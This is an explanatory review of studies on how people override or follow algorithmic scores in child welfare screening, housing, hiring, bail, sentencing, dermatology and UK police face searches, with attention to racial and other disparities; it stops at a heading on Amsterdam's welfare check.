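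Overrides of high scores also seem to have improved. Without the tool, children who would have scored 20 and whom teams chose not to investigate later had harm scores almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was about 0.1. (The drop is significant only at the looser 10% level.)

To estimate what the algorithm would have done alone, Grimon and Mills ranked the control group by score and simulated an investigation of the top 30%.

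| Who decides | Type of evidence | Later harm to children | Gaps in who gets investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | Observed | Baseline | Black children about 20 points more likely than others; no clear gap by ethnicity, sex or income |
| Workers with the score | Observed | 0.05 standard deviations lower | Smaller than with the score alone in all four comparisons, though some estimates are imprecise |
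| Score alone | Simulated | At best, about the same as workers with the score | Significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers alone would investigate |

The biggest change by race was among children with below-median scores. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children in this group than other children, while with it the rates were similar. But the sample contained only about 170 Black children, and the smallest group compared had 23. The gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also fell by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software error.

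The simulation of harm is designed to favour the algorithm. It assumes that when workers investigated a child the algorithm would have skipped, that child would have come to no extra harm without the investigation. Even so, under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, the algorithm did not beat workers who had the score.

The simulated rule is a weak benchmark, though. It would have been illegal, because Colorado requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record. A model that also used the allegation might do much better. The trial also didn't randomise the power to override the score, which every team had. It is therefore good evidence that giving workers a score helped, but weaker evidence that letting them override it helped.

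### Housing in Allegheny County

Better scores do not always narrow a racial gap in decisions. US agencies that receive federal money for homeless services must rank people by need. Allegheny County used to do this with the VI-SPDAT, a long interview that covered topics such as drug use and mental illness. In August 2020 it switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a score from 1 to 10 calculated from county records. The score combines predictions of whether someone will go to jail, enter hospital for a mental health or addiction problem, or visit an emergency room at least four times in the next year.

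In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) studied 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the switch. Black and white people with the same interview score had been equally likely to get a place in a housing program, but white people tended to score higher, so more of them qualified. The new scores were similar for both groups, and decisions soon came to follow them. Yet the gap did not shrink, as the share of Black clients who got a place rose from 14.5% to 19.5% and the share of white clients from 17.6% to 23.3%.

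Much of the remaining gap came from a backup questionnaire, which staff used when the county had too few records on a person, such as someone who had just moved there. The higher of the two scores counted, so the questionnaire could raise a person's priority but never lower it. About 24.5% of white clients took it, compared with 11.8% of Black clients, mostly because the county had poorer data on white clients. Of those who took it, 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients got a place. These figures imply that among clients who didn't take it, about 21% of white clients and 20% of Black clients got a place.

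Part of the difference among people who took the questionnaire may reflect eligibility rules, which give weight to long-term homelessness and disability, both somewhat more common among white clients. After adjusting for these rules, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues no longer found a statistically significant racial gap in this group, but the estimated gap was only slightly smaller and was based on 371 assessments. The pandemic also changed housing policy in the same period. One of the researchers, Vaithianathan, led the development of the new score.

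Overrides probably explain little of this gap, because strict eligibility rules left staff with much less freedom than a judge or a call screener has. Staff sometimes gave the questionnaire when the rules did not require it, however. An outside evaluation before the launch had found that the models worked consistently across racial groups. But it tested only the models, so it could not show the effect of staff combining them with a questionnaire that one group took twice as often.

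### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. Workers typically left after about three months, so firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. Introducing the test made new hires stay about 25% longer.

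Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over a better-rated one, so a single hire could produce several exceptions. They divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose two applicants rated green and two rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for two jobs. Hiring both yellows would make four exceptions, because each is hired over two greens. Hiring one of each would make one exception, a rate of 25%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

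Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays about 6% shorter for each increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate. These managers might have faced weaker green applicants, so Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Managers did not seem to be trading longer stays for productivity, since exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour in the firms that recorded it.

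The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned down an offer. The result held in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

The study measures the quality of hires, not prejudice. Hoffman and colleagues use "bias" for anything that leads a manager to act against the firm's interest, including overconfidence after an interview or a fondness for people with the same hobbies. They had no data on applicants' race or sex. Managers who rejected green applicants out of racism would look the same in these figures as managers who were poor judges of character. So would managers who made exceptions to correct for a test that was unfair to some group, but whose hires left early.

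### Why the results differ from those in court

Much of the contrast comes from the rule each study used for comparison. Compared with following the tool every time, judges' overrides widened Kentucky's racial gap from 3.3 points to 9.3, while caseworkers' overrides narrowed Allegheny County's from 17.9 to 7.1. The final gaps are fairly close, although they concern very different decisions. Kentucky's lenient cut-off left judges little room to narrow the gap and a lot of room to widen it. The Allegheny tool's cut-off of 15 did the opposite for caseworkers. Judges could therefore look worse than caseworkers even if both groups were equally prejudiced.

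Whether an override is justified also depends on what the score predicts. Allegheny's tool predicted new reports and foster care placements, which depend on who gets reported and on the agency's own choices. Call screeners were trying to judge whether a child was in danger now, so they had good reason to depart from the score. A bail score predicts something closer to what a judge has to decide, so departing from it needs more justification, although judges also have uneven policing to correct for.

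Private information can't be the whole explanation. Call screeners knew the allegation and could check the records behind a score, which helps explain how they caught the faulty scores. But Kentucky judges also heard a description of the alleged crime, and the hiring managers had résumés and interviews, so having extra facts evidently doesn't guarantee that people use them well. Knowing which facts the score leaves out may help. The Colorado workers knew that their score summarised only family history, and their supervisors still remembered this at the end of the trial.

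Training could have taught them that, whereas some Virginia judges said nobody had trained them to use their score. But none of these studies compared trained with untrained reviewers, so the effect of training is a guess. Experience of making decisions without a score is a less likely explanation, because judges in both states had that too.

Colorado's workers decided in teams, and Allegheny's screeners and supervisors often consulted one another, while a judge usually decides alone. Discussion may expose a weak reason for an override. In Colorado, racial and other gaps narrowed more on some measures when larger teams used the tool, but team sizes were not randomly assigned. The control group is evidence against discussion being the main reason the gaps narrowed, because its teams discussed every case in the same way, without a score, and still investigated low-risk Black children far more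 often than other low-risk children.

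## Controlled experiments with human reviewers

An experiment can show whether a person's group caused reviewers to treat them differently, which court and agency records rarely can. The researcher writes two versions of a case file that differ only in the person's group, attaches the same advice to both, and randomly assigns each reviewer one version. If reviewers override the advice more often for one version than for the other, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the person's group must be the reason.

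Researchers can also randomise the advice, by showing it to only some reviewers or by making it fair for some and biased for others. If they randomise only the advice, they can measure how it changes decisions, but a gap in how reviewers treat different groups may still come from other differences between the cases.

This control makes the experiments somewhat less realistic. Researchers cannot randomly assign a real defendant's race, so they have to use fictional defendants to vary it.

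### Bail scores in the hands of lay people

Green and Chen (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019) asked 554 people in June 2018 to predict how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read 25 short profiles that gave the defendant's age, alleged offence, criminal record, race and sex. A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw a risk score, and the other 250 did not.

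Green and Chen had trained the scoring model on US court records. It used neither race nor sex, and it was about as accurate as the tools in American courts. Participants earned more for better predictions, under the rule

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant got into trouble and 0 if not. For a defendant who stayed out of trouble, a prediction of 0% earned the full reward and a prediction of 50% earned three-quarters of it. Green and Chen could check every answer because they used only defendants whom courts had released. That avoids missing outcomes, but it also means the profiles don't represent everyone who comes before a bail judge.

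| Who predicted | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped people, but on average their changes to it made the predictions worse. Of the participants who saw it, 24% did better than the score over their 25 cases and 64% did worse. More confident participants performed worse, and people's opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw.

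Participants changed the score equally often for Black and white defendants, but in different directions.

| Prediction compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| The same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

A court that monitored only the number of overrides would have found a rate of 59.2% for both races and seen nothing wrong.

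Green and Chen used real defendants, so they had not randomised race. The Black defendants had, on average, more earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. After accounting for such differences, Green and Chen found no significant relationship between a defendant's race and how participants changed the score. Participants had raised the score for people with long records, although the score already included those records. This double-counting doesn't require prejudice, but still produces harsher predictions for Black defendants. Telling reviewers which facts a score already covers might therefore do more good than training them about racial bias.

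Green and Chen found more direct signs of racial bias when they measured how far the score moved people's predictions. For each defendant they calculated

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *r* is the score, *c* is the average prediction of participants who did not see it, and *t* is the average prediction of those who did. If people without the score predict 30%, the score is 50% and people with it predict 42%, the score has moved them 60% of the way and its influence is 0.6.

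When the score was lower than participants' own predictions, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, and race still mattered after Green and Chen accounted for criminal record. Participants gave more weight to these higher scores when the defendant was Black, which fits the definition of selective adherence. The effect was small in absolute terms, though. Higher scores raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.076).

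### When a score changes what people care about

A judge has to predict a defendant's risk and then decide whether that risk justifies jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether an algorithmic risk score changes the decision as well as the prediction. The study gave 2,140 lay participants either bail cases or applications for government home improvement loans.

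Earlier experiments had compared only decisions made with and without a score. If people with the score detained more defendants, they might have judged the defendants to be riskier or become less willing to accept the same risk. Green and Chen distinguished these explanations by comparing decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

The score improved people's predictions in both settings, but it also changed how they acted on those predictions. In the bail cases, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3% less aid. The racial effect is small, but the loan result would matter to a government that had set up the programme to help people with low incomes. Testing the score's accuracy could not have revealed either change, and neither could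 testing the participants' accuracy, which had improved.

### Judges sentencing poor and affluent defendants

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) randomly assigned 340 judges with sentencing experience to read one of four versions of a file about a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge then chose probation, jail or prison. The man was either a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. For each man, one version included information about his risk of reoffending and the other did not. The risk information was the same for both men.

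The percentages below, from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, are the probabilities that a judge chose jail or prison.

| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient towards the poor man without the risk information and harsher towards him with it. Skeem and colleagues had tentatively expected the information to make no difference to the gap. They suggest that poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame for his crime but more likely to reoffend. A risk score may turn a judge's attention from blame to risk. The experiment is evidence that the information changed the sentences, but it did not measure what the judges were thinking.

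With about 85 judges per version, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Skeem and colleagues chose a case that could reasonably lead to either probation or jail, because irrelevant facts are most likely to sway a judge when the law leaves the decision open. They warn that the effect may be weaker in a real court, where a judge has a longer case file and meets the defendant. It also may not extend to other crimes or to people at low risk, they caution.

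The experiment can't show which sentences were fairer, because the defendants were invented, so there are no reoffending outcomes to check, and because the judges weren't only predicting reoffending. People who think hardship should count in a defendant's favour will see the risk information as the source of the unfairness, while people who think both men deserved the same sentence will object to both rows of the table.

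### Advice about teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

The 605 participants in the first experiment followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias. But their test was narrower than the usual definition, because comparing the two advisers would not reveal whether participants deferred too much to both.

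The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, so replacing an agency's human advisers with software would not have prevented it.

The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. This experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be less prone to selective adherence than other people in general, or more careful about how they answer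 a researcher's questions on ethnicity. The result of the second experiment may also have been due to chance. Repeating the test on civil servants in a country without a recent scandal would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Doctors diagnosing light and dark skin

In medicine, researchers can compare the reviewer's decision with a correct answer. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed pictures of skin disease to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries, as if patients had sent them in for a remote diagnosis. According to MIT Media Lab's *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease*, the 364 pictures came from dermatology textbooks and other sources and covered 46 diseases. Most showed one of eight inflammatory conditions, such as Lyme disease.

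Dermatologists and primary-care doctors made a diagnosis from a picture and then received suggestions from an AI system. Without help, dermatologists were right 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%. MDedge's *Despite An AI Assist, Imaging Study Shows Disparities* reports that the suggestions increased accuracy by 33% among dermatologists and 69% among primary-care doctors. These relative gains amount to about 13 percentage points for each group, raising accuracy to roughly 51% and 32%.

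Dermatologists and primary-care doctors were both less accurate on dark skin, defined here as types 5 and 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, a narrower group than the one Buolamwini and Gebru used. Groh and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened among primary-care doctors when they had the AI's help, although they describe the system itself as fair. They did not report that the gap widened among dermatologists.

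A fair AI system can widen the gap in doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin if doctors use its suggestions unequally. Suppose its suggestions correct a doctor's mistakes on 15 of every 100 pictures of light skin. If its suggestions for dark skin are equally good but the doctor accepts only enough of them to correct 10 mistakes per 100 pictures, the gap grows by five percentage points. Scoring the AI separately on each skin tone would not reveal this.

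Inexperience, rather than prejudice, could explain the doctors' decisions. A generalist who has seen few examples of a disease on dark skin may not recognise that a suggestion is right, whereas a dermatologist can compare it with past patients. If so, practice with pictures of dark skin should narrow the gap. The system may also have improved diagnoses for patients with dark skin even as the gap grew, if it helped patients with light skin more. A hospital would then have to decide whether to wait for better training or accept a larger gap in return for fewer wrong diagnoses.

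### Reviewers who follow biased advice

In the experiments on bail, sentencing and skin disease, reviewers used the advice unequally across groups, even though the advice didn't take group into account. Experiments on hiring have also tested the opposite problem, in which the reviewer has to notice that the advice is biased.

In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people screened job applicants with the help of simulated AI systems, some of which favoured a particular racial group. Without advice, people chose applicants from different groups at equal rates. When the advice was biased, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models. If a system always recommended the favoured group, reviewers who followed it 90% of the time would correct only one biased recommendation in ten.

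The 90% figure is the highest the researchers recorded, not an average. The candidates were also similar in quality, so participants who saw no reason to prefer either one may have used the recommendation to break the tie. Each of those choices would be defensible by itself, but an employer who made hundreds of them would still discriminate. Real applicants usually differ more, which would give recruiters more reasons to disagree with a bad recommendation.

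The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated by gender or was programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so human review did not prevent discrimination.

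Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected the results. The same group of people therefore let biased advice through and added some bias of their own to fair advice. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

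A rule against overrides would have had opposite effects in these experiments. Green and Chen's participants would have wrongly labelled fewer defendants of both races as dangerous if they had copied the score, whereas the University of Washington's participants would have discriminated slightly more if they had copied the advice. An organisation that doesn't know whether its system is biased can't tell from its override rate whether banning overrides would help or do harm.

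### How attitudes to AI affect what people accept

Reviewers also differ in how willing they are to disagree with a machine. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 Americans who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and deliberately added the mistakes.

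Each person checked ten figures. The first three were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of them wrong, and only these seven counted towards the results. Beck and colleagues also varied whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI.

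Those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. People who liked AI let mistakes through more often. Sap and colleagues similarly found that beliefs mattered more than race when people rated offensive posts, but the result is more surprising here because each figure was either right or wrong.

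The sceptics' advantage depends on how often the machine is wrong, and in this test it was wrong more than half the time. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of mistakes and wrongly rejects 25% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 15%. The sceptic is more accurate when more than 40% of the figures are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, the enthusiast is right about 84% of the time and the sceptic 75%. A company with a very accurate system could lose accuracy by choosing sceptical reviewers, though it might still want them if a missed mistake does much more harm than a needless correction.

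Attitudes were also the only factor in this study that Beck and colleagues could not assign at random, so sceptics might have differed from other participants in other ways, such as being better at reading tables. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and the time each person spent, but they could not rule out every such difference.

The other results come from random assignment. People who had to type in a correction let more mistakes through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the rest, but the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a clear difference.

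Many organisations demand extra work from anyone who overrides a recommendation, as Allegheny County did when it required supervisors to document their reasons. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that such rules discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. They propose having one person decide whether an output is wrong and another fix it. That would be harder in a bank or a court, where a written reason helps others check for prejudice.

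More careful reviewers would still have missed many of the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of those caused by a garbled number, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. And because they reviewed tables rather than decisions about people, the study can't show whether sceptics override fairly. A loan officer who distrusts the bank's software may catch more of its errors but also rely more on their own prejudices.

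### Stakes, expertise and realism

Small stakes are a weakness of most of these experiments. Green and Chen paid participants in their bail study up to $2 extra for accuracy, but someone who copied every score would have earned only about four cents more than the average participant who saw the scores. The much higher stakes in court could make a judge more careful than an online worker. Laboratory studies also leave out the fear of blame that Albright described among Kentucky judges, and that fear could make a judge harsher.

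Green and Chen defend using lay people by citing other experiments in which judges showed many of the same racial and cognitive biases, and financial professionals showed some biases more strongly than the public. Lay studies are also quick enough to run before an agency adopts a tool, whereas records become available only after the tool has affected thousands of people. But they concede that judges know more about bail than their participants did and may be less willing to take advice. In one survey they cite, fewer than 10% of judges thought that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. Lay experiments may therefore overstate how much a score influences a judge and understate how often a judge overrides it.

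Studies with professionals have had mixed results. Dutch civil servants showed no selective adherence, and dermatologists used the AI's help more evenly than generalists did. But recruiters and bankers followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, and judges with sentencing experience reversed their treatment of a poor defendant when they saw a risk score. Knowing the subject may help a reviewer recognise a correct suggestion, as it seems to have helped the dermatologists. It is less clear why it would help a recruiter notice that a system favours men, since each recommendation can look reasonable alone and the pattern may show only across many applicants.

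A more realistic experiment could find more bias or less. Green and Chen's participants read the word "black" or "white" in a profile, while a judge also learns the defendant's name and sees their face, which might make race more influential. But each fact stands out more in a short profile than in a real case file, which gives a judge many other things to think about. Some of Green and Chen's participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and hidden their prejudices, because they read 25 profiles in a row, most likely of both races. Skeem and colleagues' judges each read about only one defendant, so they had little chance to guess that the study was about social class.

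Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on the decisions of real courts. The large shifts in Skeem and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this, because the average hardly moved there either. If equal numbers of judges read each version, about 53% chose jail or prison with or without the risk information, since the increase for the poor man cancelled out the decrease for the affluent one. A small average effect in court records could hide similar changes in who goes to jail, as it did in Virginia.

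## Two deployed systems: police face search and Amsterdam's welfare check

When British police check a face match suggested by software, or Amsterdam officials check a welfare application that software has flagged, a mistake can lead to an arrest or an investigation, whereas a mistake in an experiment usually harms nobody. Evaluators tested both systems for bias, and a person reviewed each system's output before anyone acted on it.

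### How British police search for a face

Police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people held at police stations. Forces across the UK share these images through the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

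The software, made by the German company Cognitec, scores how similar each custody image is to the picture and lists the closest ones that reach a match threshold. As in NIST's tests, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed matches.

A trained operator compares the listed faces with the picture. If the operator thinks one matches, an investigating officer checks the match again and is supposed to find other evidence before acting. An override here means rejecting a face the software suggested.

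### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies*. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The database held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in the other 3,914, so any face the software suggested in those was wrong.

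With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also suggests faces when the suspect isn't in the database. The last five columns of the table give the share of searches for people not in the database that produced a false match.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
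| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The gap between Black and white people is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratio of their rates is uncertain because there were almost no false matches for white people.

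The strictest threshold, 0.9, removed the false matches, but the rate of correct matches differed by race. The software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. Police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, so a missed match can hurt the person they are looking for.

The Home Office says that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches. It also says the software was more likely to wrongly suggest people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's test, the software found the right person that often only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, so police were probably using a setting at which the gap in false matches between groups was large.

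The test covered each group well but not the pictures police use. Most of the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well posed, while a suspect's face on CCTV may be blurred or half hidden. The laboratory notes that picture quality changes the similarity scores, so the test's error rates may not apply to real searches.

A false match mainly affects the innocent person in the database, who may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and sex of these people if the mix of suspects matched arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would make up 27% of the false matches at the top of the list, although they account for about 7% of arrests among the six groups. For Black women the figures are 9% and 1%, and for white men 29% and 69%. But these estimates assume a database with equal numbers from each group. A database with more white men would create more chances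 for a false match with a white man, as in NIST's searches.

The laboratory did not test the operators, so its results can't show how many of the wrong faces they would have rejected.

### Police raise the threshold, then lower it

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. It acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

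At 25,000 searches a month, a fall of that size means about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead each month. Some of those leads would have pointed to the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the true matches, but a strict threshold probably loses more when the picture is poor, so the forces may have had good reason to complain. But the number of leads is a bad measure of what they lost, because wrong suggestions also count as leads. It would have been better to check how many of a sample of leads identified the right person.

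Police had reissued their training and guidance by the time the Home Office published the results. The Home Office said checks by operators and officers reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

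Better software was available. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the tested version dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had updated it several times since. The Home Office had also bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. The laboratory tested the Idemia software, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test says the software has settings that give high accuracy with no significant differences between groups.

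The police inspectorate examined the human checks in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article on the inspection, reports that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Some had not looked for enough other evidence, and in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the match. Inspectors also found that users had searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several faces. In the same month, November 2026, the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

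### People who confirmed a false match

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database up to November 2025. Two months later, officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that the software had matched his custody image with CCTV footage of the burglar. Choudhury, who has a beard, says the man in the footage had none, looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin. Both men had curly hair. Police held Choudhury for almost ten hours. They had his photograph only because officers had wrongly arrested him before, after someone attacked him on a night out.

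Thames Valley Police said that the arrest was based on the investigating officers' own visual assessment and that racial profiling had not influenced it. The force also told Choudhury that bias in the technology might have contributed. He suspects that the officer saw "a brown person with curly hair" and looked no further. If he is right, this was selective adherence. The officer may instead have trusted the software too much or found the two faces hard to tell apart. There isn't enough published information to tell which explanation is correct.

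In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In several of them, a witness confirmed the software's mistake. Police investigating an assault on a security guard got a match for Christopher Gatlin from a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. They steered the guard towards identifying him, and Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. In another case, an employee of a shop's insurance company watched poor surveillance footage and picked Robert Williams from a set of photographs, and police did not check his alibi.

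A rule that a face search match is only a lead doesn't always prevent wrongful arrests. New York's police had such a rule when they arrested Trevis Williams, whom a victim had picked from a photo lineup. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. A lineup is a weak check on face search because the software picks out people who look like the suspect, so an honest witness can easily make the same mistake.

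In all these cases, people failed to override a wrong output, and none involved a prejudiced override of a correct one. Prejudice may still have made some of the false matches easier to believe.

The reports are good evidence of how a human check can fail, because they record the poor picture, the suggestive lineup and the alibi that nobody checked, but they can't show how often it fails. New York's police made 2,878 arrests after face searches in the first five years, but that total doesn't separate out the innocent people. The nine known cases are also a minimum, since some people may never learn that software led police to them. And when an officer correctly rejects a false match, there is no arrest for a journalist to report. The large share of Black people among the nine may be because the software makes more errors on Black faces, because police search for Black suspects more often,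 or both.

### How well people check faces

Experiments give a better idea of how often people miss false matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), participants looked for a person in lists of similar faces produced by passport software. They made errors on more than half of the lists of adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students.

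Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, most of them pairs of strangers whom one of four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. People caught some of these errors, but were less likely to catch them at stricter match thresholds, where only the closest lookalikes remain. Detection rates also differed between algorithms of similar accuracy, so a police force can't tell from an accuracy test alone which algorithm's mistakes its operators will catch.

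Raising the threshold can still be worthwhile. Suppose a low threshold produces 100 false matches and operators catch 80 of them, while a high threshold produces 10 and they catch 5. The operators' catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, but only 5 false matches get past them instead of 20.

Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers had not seen the algorithm's verdict, whereas police operators know the software has suggested a face. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, researchers attached random similarity scores to three possible matches, all innocent people. Participants thought a face looked more like the criminal if it had a high score, and 74% identified one of the three as the criminal. In a second task, random information about past crimes had a similar effect, and 57% picked an innocent person. The second result matters for searches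 of custody images, because everyone pictured has been in police custody.

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that the algorithm's decisions influenced reviewers more when masks hid part of the face, yet the reviewers stayed just as confident. Other poor pictures, such as blurred CCTV images, might also make people rely more on the software.

People are also generally worse at recognising faces from racial groups other than their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. *Effects of Changes in Background Colour* cites meta-analyses in which people were more likely to wrongly think they had seen a face before if it belonged to another group. The effect also appears when people compare two pictures side by side, as police operators do. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race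 faces*, found that people matched faces from their own group more accurately.

This can make a human check unequal even if the operator has no prejudice. Suppose a white operator wrongly accepts 20% of the false matches for white people and 30% of those for Black people. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.8, the software would produce 550 false matches in 10,000 searches for Black people who are not in the database, and four in the same number of searches for white people. The operator would accept about 165 of the 550 and, on average, fewer than one of the four. The check would remove most of the errors in both groups, but the ratio of errors for Black people to errors for white people would grow from about 140 to about 200.

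Having someone of the suspect's own group check the match may not help much. Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (2021), in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, found that knowing a face improved recognition several times more than sharing the person's race did, and police operators rarely know the people on the list. Wang and colleagues found that people who were good at matching faces from their own group tended to be good at matching others. Choosing operators for their skill at matching faces could therefore reduce errors for every group, though it might not close the gap between groups.

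### Amsterdam's Smart Check

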